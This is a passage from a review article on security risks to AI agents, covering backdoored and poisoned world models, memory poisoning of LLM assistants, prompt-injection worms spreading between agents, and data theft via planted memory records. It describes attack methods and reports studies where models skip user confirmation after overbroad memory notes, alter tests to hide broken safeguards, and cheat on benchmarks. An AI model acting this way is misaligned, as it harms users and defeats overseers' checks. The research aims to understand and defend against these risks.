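In either version, inspecting the recordings or the world model would reveal little, because the recordings look safe and the world model is exactly the one its publisher released. The clearest signs are in the generated experience, but there is so much of it that a developer may never look at it. Liu and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, in which an attacker poisons the generator itself. A single poisoned generator could supply false demonstrations to many robot policies whose developers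 never handled the original data. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a close precedent in software, a compiler that adds a back door to programs whose source code is clean.

### A model that arrives with a backdoor

The supplier of a world model can build a backdoor into it without tampering with anyone else's data. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who does this and then publishes the model. The supplier first trains a normal agent, then freezes the part that chooses actions and retrains only the world model. This training alters the world model until the frozen part favours the attacker's action whenever a coloured ball is in view. When no ball has appeared, the retraining keeps the agent's decisions close to what they were before.

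A further objective makes the effect last after the ball has gone. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between the agent's action and the attacker's, where 0 is a perfect match. These are averages for two simulated tasks:

| Agent | No backdoor, ball in view | Backdoor, ball in view | Backdoor, ball gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
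| TD-MPC2 | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.866 |

Control was less exact on the other tasks, where the average gap with the ball in view ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. When no ball appeared, the agents kept at least 98.8 per cent of their normal performance.

The last column complicates the earlier finding that a disturbed latent state recovers quickly. An attacker who controls training can train the recurrent state of DreamerV3 or R2-Dreamer to retain a false preference. On one DreamerV3 task, leaving out the objective for lasting control raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.80, measured after the ball had gone. TD-MPC2 makes a new plan each time from a short history, so the ball's effect largely faded once it was out of view. On one task, TD-MPC2's performance fell by 99.8 per cent when the ball stayed in view for a whole episode, compared with about 18 per cent when it appeared only briefly in the middle.

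These results also come from simulation, with ten episodes for each condition. The ball was part of a computer-generated scene with fixed lighting. In one task, moving it two centimetres cut the share of otherwise successful episodes that the attack spoiled from 100 per cent to as little as 67 per cent, which suggests that a real object under changing light might work less reliably. Huang and colleagues adapted three existing defences and tested them on one task. The most useful one removed parts of the network that clean inputs rarely activate, then retrained the rest on clean data. This greatly weakened the attack's lasting effect, but the ball still controlled the agent while it was in view.

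### Why good accuracy does not rule out poisoning

A developer who receives a world model will probably test its predictions on held-out data, which is sensible but gives only limited information about how well the model will work for control. Researchers knew this before any of these attacks. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the problem. Training rewards the model for accurate predictions, while the user cares about how well the controller performs, and better predictions do not necessarily improve control. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of actions.

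Balancing a pole on a cart, a standard exercise in control, illustrates how a world model can have a low average error and still make a controller fail. Suppose that most of the test data shows the pole swinging freely, and that the model predicts this very well but slightly misjudges the effect of a push when the pole is nearly upright. Its average error would be very low, but the controller would still drop the pole. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can search for the errors that most harm the controller while barely raising the average error.

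In the SWAAP experiments, Hu and colleagues measured how far each poisoned model's predictions strayed from what happened. For the running dog, this error rose by about a quarter and the score fell by 25 per cent. For the pushing task, the error more than doubled but the score fell by only 8 per cent. Ranking the two attacks by prediction error would therefore put the less damaging one first. Because the error rose in both cases, comparing predictions with outcomes after an update can still give a warning. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their poisoned models are indistinguishable from clean ones.

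Checking the recordings before training was less informative. In the pushing task, a detector that looked for unusual transitions did little better than chance at separating poisoned recordings from clean ones. When the attacker put less weight on stealth, the detector caught 40 per cent of the poisoned recordings and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the clean ones.

Accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test data almost never contains the trigger. If a trigger appears in one scene in 100,000, a model that fails on every such scene loses a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. BadDreamer's poisoned model scored better than the clean one on ordinary driving. Its error on a standard measure of video realism was 22.8, compared with 29.5 for the clean model, and its planned paths were closer to those of human drivers. Shuai and colleagues do not suggest that poisoning caused the improvement,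 but a buyer choosing between the two models on these scores would have picked the one with the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe. That seems right, though testing how well an agent performs its task wouldn't be enough either. Such tests would expose a model that has become generally worse, as in SWAAP, but TrojanWorld's agents passed them when the ball was absent.

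### Shared models and the attacker's access

Few organisations can train a large world model from scratch. Rathbun and colleagues note that Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was trained on 4,096 NVIDIA H100 processors, and they expect most robot developers to build on public models of this kind. One benefit of sharing a model is that more people examine it, but a single fault can also reach many products, whose developers may have no other reason to suspect a common cause. Researchers have raised this concern about machine learning since at least 2017, when BadNets, a paper on attacking image classifiers, described the model supply chain as a vulnerability.

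The main objection to the four attacks is that they assume an attacker with unusual access. How much access they need varies a great deal:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs to know | Furthest effect tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAAP | Part of the fine-tuning data | The model's weights and training method | Behaviour in simulation |
| BadDreamer | Part of the fine-tuning data | Little beyond the format of the clips | Planning |
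| Rathbun and colleagues | Video frames in recordings for sale | The weights of the buyer's world model | Behaviour in simulation |
| TrojanWorld | The whole world model | The part of the agent that chooses actions | Behaviour in simulation |

The objection is strongest against SWAAP, because someone who can rewrite a company's robot logs and knows the exact model may have easier ways to cause trouble. Hu and colleagues ran a small test in which the attacker had only a similar model, trained on one task. The victim's average score fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on that task and from 1,290 to 1,064 on another. But the scores varied so much between episodes that this is weak evidence that the attack works without the exact model.

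Public models weaken the objection in other cases, as they do for attacks on camera images. The seller in Rathbun and colleagues' scenario still has to guess which world model the buyer will use, but guessing becomes easier as more developers use the same few models. BadDreamer requires no calculation with the model's weights. Its attacker needs to edit about 1,500 video frames convincingly and get them into the training set.

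A supplier already has the access that TrojanWorld requires, since it controls the training of its own model. It is less certain that a buyer would keep the action-choosing part of the agent fixed, as Huang and colleagues did from the start. Training a new one might weaken the backdoor. BadDreamer gives some reason to doubt that this retraining would be enough, because Shuai and colleagues poisoned the video model and then trained a planner on clean paths, and the planner still inherited the false forecast.

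All four are laboratory demonstrations on robots, cars or simulated bodies. None tests a world model of software like the maintenance agent's, which would be trained on terminal logs and web pages. Such text may be easier to alter than video, and much of it comes from places where strangers can write. Digital signatures would help a developer confirm that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released, but they give no protection if the publisher is the attacker or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

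## Persistent memory as a lasting point of attack

To poison a world model, an attacker usually needs access to its training data or to the finished model. Poisoning an agent's memory may take only an email, because the agent writes its own records from whatever it reads. The attack has three stages:

1. **Writing.** The agent reads the attacker's text during ordinary work, and the memory software stores a false record based on it.
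2. **Retrieval.** In a later session, the software selects that record as relevant to a new request.
3. **Use.** The language model relies on the record, which changes its answer or its actions.

For instance, the false directory name in the ticket sent to the maintenance agent does no harm until the agent stores it, retrieves it at the next disk alarm and deletes the directory. The attack fails if any of these steps fails, but the attacker does not need to do anything after sending the ticket.

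Ordinary prompt injection works within one session. For example, an agent might read a ticket containing an instruction to email a password file to a stranger, and obey it. The damage may last, but the text stops influencing the agent when the session ends unless something stores it.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, compared the two kinds of attack. They sent disguised emails and calendar invitations to personal assistants built from five memory designs and four language models. The assistants stored the false records about 98 per cent of the time and later acted on them about 60 per cent of the time on average. They stored a standard prompt injection text about as often, but acted on it in later sessions at most 16.7 per cent of the time. The injection text had little in common with the users' later requests, so the memory software seldom retrieved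 it.

### The chance of influence over several conversations

Suppose that an attack gets its record written with probability 0.9, and that each later conversation retrieves and uses the record with probability 0.3. The chance that the record influences one particular conversation is

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

and the chance that it influences at least one of five is

0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 0.75

So a 27 per cent risk in one conversation becomes about 75 per cent over five. It can never exceed 90 per cent, because in one case out of ten there is no record to retrieve. Treating the conversations as five independent 27 per cent risks would give 79 per cent, which is slightly too high because all five depend on the same record being written.

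The calculation assumes that, once the record exists, each conversation is independent of the others and carries the same risk, which may not be true in practice. If three users in ten raise the relevant topic every time and the rest never do, the average chance that a conversation raises it is still 0.3, but the risk over five conversations stays at 27 per cent. The risk can also grow over time, since an agent that acts on a false record may store a new record of what it did.

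Results from *MemoryDojo* suggest that the risks to later tasks can be far from independent. Yang and colleagues planted text in the first session of a series of tasks and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's aim in any later one. With a memory system called Letta, it did so in 15.3 per cent of later tasks, all of which fell within 16.7 per cent of runs. Every run had at least two later tasks, so if each had carried that risk independently, at least 28 per cent of runs would have been affected. One likely reason for the difference is that Letta keeps some notes permanently in the agent's input. A false record in those notes can affect almost every task, while one that doesn't get into them may affect none.

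The stages also interfere with one another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested four published attacks on four memory systems. Adjusting the attack text to make retrieval more likely reduced the writing rate from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. The memory software's own rewriting then lowered retrieval from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent. An attacker who improves one probability in the example may therefore worsen another. This protection is only partial, because Zang and colleagues' own attack, optimised for all three stages together, changed behaviour 19.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method.

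### How a false record gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent may come to write to memory. It may follow an instruction in something it reads. It may follow a standing policy from its developer, such as saving anything that seems useful. It may summarise a long session to free up space, a process called compaction. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model judges what is worth keeping, so a plausible false statement can enter memory without looking like a command.

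Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. They ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "written" is the share of attempts that put the false record in memory. "Then used" is the share of those records that changed the agent's response to a related request in a new session.

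| Attack class | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, then used | Hermes, written | Hermes, then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False account of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
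| Harmful step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

MPBench's headline average of 50.46 per cent measures only how often attacks were written into memory. Multiplying the two rates for each class and then averaging gives about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes. A higher writing rate also does not necessarily make an attack worse. On OpenClaw, commands that wait for the user's agreement got into memory nearly four times as often as direct ones, but their combined rates were about 9 and 8 per cent.

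Because both agents used the same model, the gap between them comes from the surrounding software. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and compacts its memory sooner. It also adds its stored memory to the model's input at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests it. Features that help an agent remember therefore also help an attacker. The tests were somewhat artificial, since for email, Slack and web pages the agent received the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted data instead of fetching it with a tool.

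In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on other models wrote to memory much more often. They studied "sleeper" memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false claim about its user that stays dormant until a relevant conversation. They used an automated search to produce reusable attack texts and tested them on 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the goal was to influence the assistant's conversation, such as the brands it recommends, and in the other 200 it was to influence the assistant's actions with tools.

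GPT-5.5 stored the false claim for 99.8 per cent of the conversation goals and 91.5 per cent of the action goals. The attacker's wording made a large difference, as a simpler attack that added a fake user review to the document succeeded with GPT-5.5 less than 5 per cent of the time. The memory software also mattered. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0 and 46.5 per cent when a separate program selected what to store after the conversation. They also fell when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

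*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies records that influence the agent only when a later request contains a trigger phrase. Such a record creates a backdoor in the memory without changing the model's weights. Memory systems that extract facts from a conversation and rewrite them used to stop many attacks, because rewriting may drop the trigger phrase or store it separately from the harmful content. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, succeeded 72 per cent of the time against a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, but 2 per cent of the time against one that used the memory system Mem0.

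MemPoison overcomes this by disguising the trigger as a name, which rewriting tends to preserve, and by linking it to the harmful content in a single statement. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time against the same assistant with Mem0. Its lowest success rate was 77 per cent across tests of three memory systems and assistants for personal, medical and financial questions. These figures count only requests that contain the trigger, so the attacker also has to get it into a later conversation, perhaps through a document that the user asks the agent to summarise.

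### From a stored record to changed behaviour

In the sleeper experiments, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often models used false records separately from how often they wrote them. To test use, they placed false records in memory alongside genuine ones and started new sessions without the original document. They tested conversation goals in discussions of three to six turns and action goals in a simulated OpenClaw task. The table shows how often the model wrote a false record with its own memory tool, then how often it used one that the software had retrieved for a related request.

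| Model | Conversation goals, written | Conversation goals, used once retrieved | Action goals, written | Action goals, used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |

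The software retrieved the false record for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests but only 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. For GPT-5.5 and conversation goals, multiplying the rates for writing, retrieval and use gives about 50 per cent, which is a better guide to the danger than 99.8 per cent.

Pulipaka and colleagues also report that, on related requests, the whole attack succeeded for 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of conversation goals and 3.0 to 66.0 per cent of action goals, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, it never succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time. A false record about invoices is therefore dangerous mainly when the user asks about invoices, though that may be enough for the attacker.

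*MemoryDojo* follows the effect over more sessions. In its main tests, Yang and colleagues used 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks in email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The last column gives the results after an automated search improved the attack text for each system.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected, improved text |
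|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

The writing rates are on the high side because they count records that kept only a fragment of the attacker's meaning. They are also a poor guide to later harm. Graphiti stored the malicious text as often as A-MEM did, but the text affected about half as many runs. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returns facts about relations between things, and those facts did not include the text.

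The improved text did more harm in later tasks than in the task in which it arrived. With A-MEM, for instance, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 19 per cent of first tasks and 44 per cent of later ones. Someone who watched only the session with the suspicious message would have missed most of the effect.

A fuller memory offers some protection. In another test, the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, so the false record was one of many entries. The attack affected at most 5.3 per cent of any system's later tasks, and none of Letta's. But runs could be as long as 60 tasks, and with Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

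Competition from genuine records weakens MemPoison less because the trigger makes a request resemble the false record much more than anything else in memory. Wang and colleagues found that the false record's retrieval rate stayed above 95 per cent as the number of genuine records rose from 1,000 to 7,000. The attack still succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time after 40 further rounds of harmless dialogue, during which the software merged, updated or discarded records as routine maintenance.

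### What newer models do

GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest model in these experiments, still acted on planted records, though less often than the highest published figures suggest. Developers have since released other models. It is hard to tell whether models are improving, because each study used different attacks and memory software.

Results differ widely between developers' models. In one *MemPoison* test of Hermes, the language model decided both what to store and how to answer. The attack changed the answer in 96 per cent of cases with GPT-4o, 71 per cent with the newer GPT-5.4 and 12 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. Three Chinese models followed the false record every time.

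Claude resisted the attacks mostly at the writing stage, when records are stored in memory. In Hermes, Claude Opus 4.6 stored the false record in only 20 per cent of cases. When separate software wrote the memories and Claude only answered, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern in the sleeper experiments, storing a false record for 6.5 per cent of the action goals but acting on 60 per cent of the records that the software retrieved for related tasks. A developer who pairs a resistant model with a less resistant memory system could therefore lose much of the model's protection.

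One explanation is that the model has the suspicious document in its context when it chooses what to save to memory, but only a short note when it later chooses how to act. By then the note looks like something the user said or the agent learned. Relying on such notes is reasonable, since a memory that the agent had to check at every step would be of little use.

### Attacks on deployed assistants

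Security researchers have also reported memory poisoning in commercial products. Dash and colleagues cite cases involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. Independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported the Gemini case in 2025, and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the Bedrock case the same year. Microsoft's Defender team published its own report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, in February 2026.

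Microsoft uses the term "AI recommendation poisoning" for attempts to plant lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory, much like the fake brand preferences in the sleeper experiments. An attacker could profit from this without breaking into any system, and the user might never notice that a suggestion came from an old web page. Dash and colleagues present the three cases as evidence that the risk is practical but don't say how many users were affected. A researcher's demonstration also differs from a crime, and the cases don't show how common successful attacks are.

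Pulipaka and colleagues tested the writing stage on live websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false record in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 stored it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their main tests, so these figures are not general success rates. This selection matters most for Claude, which had resisted nearly all of the action goals. Still, the live tests show that attacks developed in a simulated assistant can work on the real product.

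An attack on a shared assistant can affect more people. Wang and colleagues give the example of agents that serve a whole channel in a workplace chat program and build up one memory for everyone in it. An attacker who compromised a single account could plant a record that influences the agent's answers to every other member.

### Text that copies itself between agents

A poisoned memory can also be a source of new attacks. If an agent's false record leads it to send a message, and another agent stores what the message says, the attack has reproduced. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, demonstrated this with three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on repairs. Many agents keep their memory, standing instructions and scheduled tasks in ordinary text files. In the experiments, the spread followed a cycle:

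1. An agent reads malicious text in a chat channel or document.
2. It writes the text, or a version of it, into one of its own files.
3. At the next scheduled check, the software loads the file into the language model's input.
4. The model sends a message containing the text to a shared channel.
5. Another agent reads the message, and the cycle begins again.

Nobody has to click on anything after the original message. Zha and Wang found 31 files or similar stores across the three frameworks that could carry the text. The most dangerous were lists of scheduled tasks, which the software regularly presents to the model as work to do. The agents followed text from these lists more often than text from files that hold memories or describe the agent's identity, though Zha and Wang report compliance only as "high" or "lower".

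In each framework, the text spread through a chain of three agents. It also spread unchanged through a chain that crossed frameworks, because all the agents could read the same language. In one test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the text to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent used that ability to carry out the attacker's instructions.

In one framework, an agent that lost permission to send messages stayed infected but could not infect others. When it lost permission to write files instead, it did not keep the text that had infected it but could still pass it on. Stopping both effects required removing both permissions, which also prevented the agent from doing much of its normal work.

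The results show that the cycle is possible, but not that an outbreak is likely. All the agents and accounts belonged to the researchers. The two language models compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied in 100 per cent of trials, but Zha and Wang do not say how many trials there were, and both models were old by 2026. Zha and Wang also warn, but did not test, that the text could reach every connected agent within minutes where scheduled checks are frequent. An outbreak keeps growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, and a chain of three can't establish that.

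Some earlier computer worms spread by sending themselves to everyone in a victim's address book. They carried code that had to run on the recipient's computer, so they usually worked on only one kind of system. The text in these experiments can work on any system that reads it and treats it as an instruction.

Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, which reverses the usual view of integrity. This is less new than they suggest. Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s already barred trusted programs from reading less trusted data, because the data could corrupt what the programs did next. But an agent that handles email can't follow that rule, because it has to read messages from strangers.

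### Stolen records

An agent's memory is also worth stealing because it may hold passwords, customers' names or a household's daily routine, gathered in one place and already summarised. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, treats memory leakage as a separate threat from memory poisoning, since an attacker can extract records without changing any.

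The simplest way to obtain someone else's records from memory is to ask for them. If the memory software selects records by their similarity to a request and does not check who is making it, a well-chosen question could retrieve them. Databases have a similar weakness when an application does not check permissions, but a database administrator can usually attach a permission to each row. This is harder with memory, because a single record may combine facts from several people who have different rights to see them.

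Attackers can also poison memory to steal data. In one test by Torres and colleagues, an email that appeared to come from a vendor's client services department asked the assistant to cc an outside address on future correspondence. If the assistant stores this as a normal office procedure, it leaks every later message to that address while appearing to do ordinary work. Attacks of this type, when phrased as firm instructions, succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time with some combinations of model and memory system. Zha and Wang used malicious text to make an infected agent read its own instructions and working files, then send their contents to an outside channel.

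Pulipaka and colleagues found that goals involving data theft were among the harder ones to get into memory, while false commercial preferences were among the easiest. The models may detect the danger in an instruction to upload files more readily than in a false preference. An attacker might avoid detection by presenting the leak as routine record-keeping, as in Torres and colleagues' example.

### Records that survive deletion

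Deleting a false record may not remove its content, because the memory software may already have repeated that content in other records. Yang and colleagues checked whether retrieved text came from the original false record or from one that the software had created or altered in a later session. With the improved attack text, between 37 and 63 per cent of the retrievals that returned malicious content included at least one of these later records, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original at that point would have left the content in place. Deleting it before the agent had used it would presumably have prevented many of the copies.

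The same process could preserve a real secret. Suppose an employee tells the maintenance agent a password and later asks it to forget the conversation. The agent may delete its note of the conversation but keep a repair summary that includes the password. Deleted files can also survive in backups, but backups usually keep exact copies that an administrator can search for, while a summary may express the same fact in different words and be harder to find.

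A secret can also remain in a world model's input, as Imgrund and colleagues point out. Suppose the maintenance agent displays a configuration file containing a password and then deletes the file. Trying to read the file on the real server will now produce an error, but the password is still in the history that the software sends to the world model. An attacker might persuade the agent to simulate a command that reads the file, and the model could reproduce the password in its predicted output.

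A good world model should predict the error, because the same history shows that the file no longer exists. But the password remains in the model's input, and prompt injection might still extract it. Imgrund and colleagues published no complete attack of this kind, so its success rate is unknown.

If the language model that runs the agent holds the same history, the world model adds little exposure during the session. The risk is greater if the world model runs as a separate service, perhaps at another company, or if the software stores the world model's predictions in persistent memory. To delete the password completely, the developer would have to find it in the terminal history, the logs of simulated commands and every memory record derived from either.

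## Harm from memory and prediction without an attacker

The attacks on memory in the previous section all began with someone planting text for an agent to store, but an agent can also do serious damage by acting on a note it stored from a harmless request. Suppose an administrator who is clearing out scratch files tells the maintenance agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent stores this as a general preference, and a month later it wipes a customer database without asking.

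### Does security need an adversary?

On one view, harm without an attacker is an accident and belongs to safety engineering, because security deals with people who intend harm. The distinction has a practical basis, since an attacker may study an alarm system and look for a way around it, which a worn valve can't do. Wang and colleagues therefore want a claim about an attack to include the adversary's goal, access, knowledge and budget. A claim about an accident should instead include the operating conditions, such as the sensors, the disturbances and the range of the training data.

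On the other view, an unauthorised effect on a system is enough. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe what happens to information and services, whoever causes it. The US standards agency NIST took this view in January 2026, when it asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its request in the Federal Register (2026) lists the behaviour of uncompromised models as a possible threat to all three. NIST announced that the request covered models that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

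Neither view handles every case well. A failed disk makes a service unavailable, but few people would call that a cyber incident. The deployment script with the unset variable is harder to classify. The agent had permission to run it, so in one sense the deletion of the system folder was authorised. If "unauthorised" instead means that the owner never agreed to the result, almost every damaging bug counts as a security incident.

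In the script case, the agent was right that it had permission but mispredicted the result. In the customer database case, the administrator had waived confirmation only for scratch files, so the agent was wrong to think it had permission, even though it predicted the result correctly. The database mistake is an authorisation failure, which security has always covered and which can happen without malice. The script mistake looks like an ordinary fault unless a runtime checker relies on the agent's prediction, in which case the wrong prediction also leads to a wrong authorisation.

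Agents that developers were still training or evaluating caused real intrusions in 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an interview with the security researcher Joshua Saxe in ChinaTalk. The first view can cover such cases only by treating the agent as the adversary, which would be a strange way to describe the maintenance agent, since it was applying what it had recorded as its user's wishes. The second view is more useful here, provided that "unauthorised" means beyond what someone allowed, which is a separate question from who is legally responsible.

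### The memory trap

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of failure in controlled experiments with five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the first experiment, each model carried out 20 minor chores for a software developer, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to ask, using one of six phrasings. The model then finished the chore and wrote a note with its memory tool.

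The researchers loaded this note into a new session and gave the model one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to consult the user. In the other 100, an optional check would reveal a problem. Another model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. An action counted as unsafe if the model took it without consulting the user or running the check. The model still had instructions to be careful with irreversible actions.

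In one task, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of ten runs without memory, but in all ten when its memory contained a note from an earlier file deletion. The table gives the rate of unsafe actions on the 100 everyday tasks that called for consulting the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Model's own note |
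|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

With notes, the rates on coding tasks were within 9 points of those on welfare and housing decisions. A request made during a coding task therefore affected welfare and housing decisions almost as much as decisions about software.

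The failure can start when the model writes the note or when it uses it. Let H be the original session and m the memory. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations in which the user's request applies, and sc(m) for those that the memory covers. The note is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

which means that it covers at least one situation outside the original request. A transcript keeps the original scope, so sc(m) = sc(H), and any harm it causes must come from how the model reads it. The middle column shows that this happens too.

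A judge model rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. One note recorded a reply about a single deletion as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Narrower wording gave little protection, as notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the broadest. An administrator who reads an agent's notes could therefore miss the danger.

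Even when the scripted user only asked the model to prioritise speed during a chore, and didn't mention confirmation, Sonnet 4.6's notes led to unsafe actions in 51 to 72 per cent of later runs, depending on the type of task.

Notes also affected the models' judgement. After users in distress had asked for kindness, all five Claude models preferred the user's poem to a better one 26 to 35 percentage points more often. After users had complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. A bias towards the user's work, as with the poems, could matter in an agent that reviews security changes.

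### Tests that hide broken safeguards

A third experiment was closer to ordinary security work. In ten sessions, the models repaired small software projects in which the program was correct but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. They then received 50 cases with the opposite fault, in which a correct test had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The models could not edit the program, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem. Liang and colleagues counted how often a model instead altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

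They also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. The last two columns below show how many percentage points the notes added to the cheating rate, one for all runs and the other for only those that finished before reaching a 300-message limit.

| Model | Safeguard fault hidden, no memory | Safeguard fault hidden, own notes | Added cheating, all runs | Added cheating, finished runs |
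|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 78.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 82.3% | 16 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 76.8% | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 41.2% | 45 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1 | 12 |

Across all runs, memory increased cheating more in the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent with memory. In one run, the model first declined to edit a test it had been told not to touch. After its submission failed, it cited the pattern in its notes and edited the test.

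The experiments give good reason to doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem, but they don't show that greater capability generally makes it worse. Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed across all runs. Among finished runs, cheating increased more for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 4.7, partly because Opus 4.7 already cheated in 88 per cent of them without memory. On the broken safeguards, Opus 4.8 did much better than the weaker models. Each result also depends on only six sets of notes per model, and the share of faults that Opus 4.8 hid rose from 8 per cent after five repair sessions to 41 per cent after ten, then fell to 18 per cent after fifteen.

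The main limitation is that five of the six models are Claude models. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes, and only 15 per cent of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94 per cent for the Claude models. Its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions on every set of tasks, and the share of faults it hid rose from 36 to 96 per cent. It finished too few ImpossibleBench runs for a comparison.

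The sessions were also scripted, the software loaded the notes without searching for them, and every later task was designed to fall outside the original request. The evidence is of behaviour in simulation, and it shows little about how often the trap occurs in real use.

### Plans that look better than they are

Prediction has a similar problem, because a planner tends to select the world model's mistakes. Write the predicted value of a plan a as

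predicted value(a) = true value(a) + error(a)

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is the one with the largest favourable error. That error averages about 2.5 standard deviations. With ten plans it would average about 1.5, so comparing more plans raises the chosen plan's predicted value without making the plan any better.

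Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models with no attacker present. In one simulated task, a standard planner used DINO-WM to guide an agent through a door between two rooms, trying 300 action sequences in each round of its search. Its plans solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the model predicted increasingly good results. The model's predictions of how well a plan would do distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

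Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved in an earlier round of the search. The other six failed at most 8 per cent. These figures are for a single search. An agent that could act, look again and make a second plan, with ten rounds per search, solved 88 per cent of the room problems, so frequent replanning hides or corrects much of the error.

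A mathematical result suggests that developers can't remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

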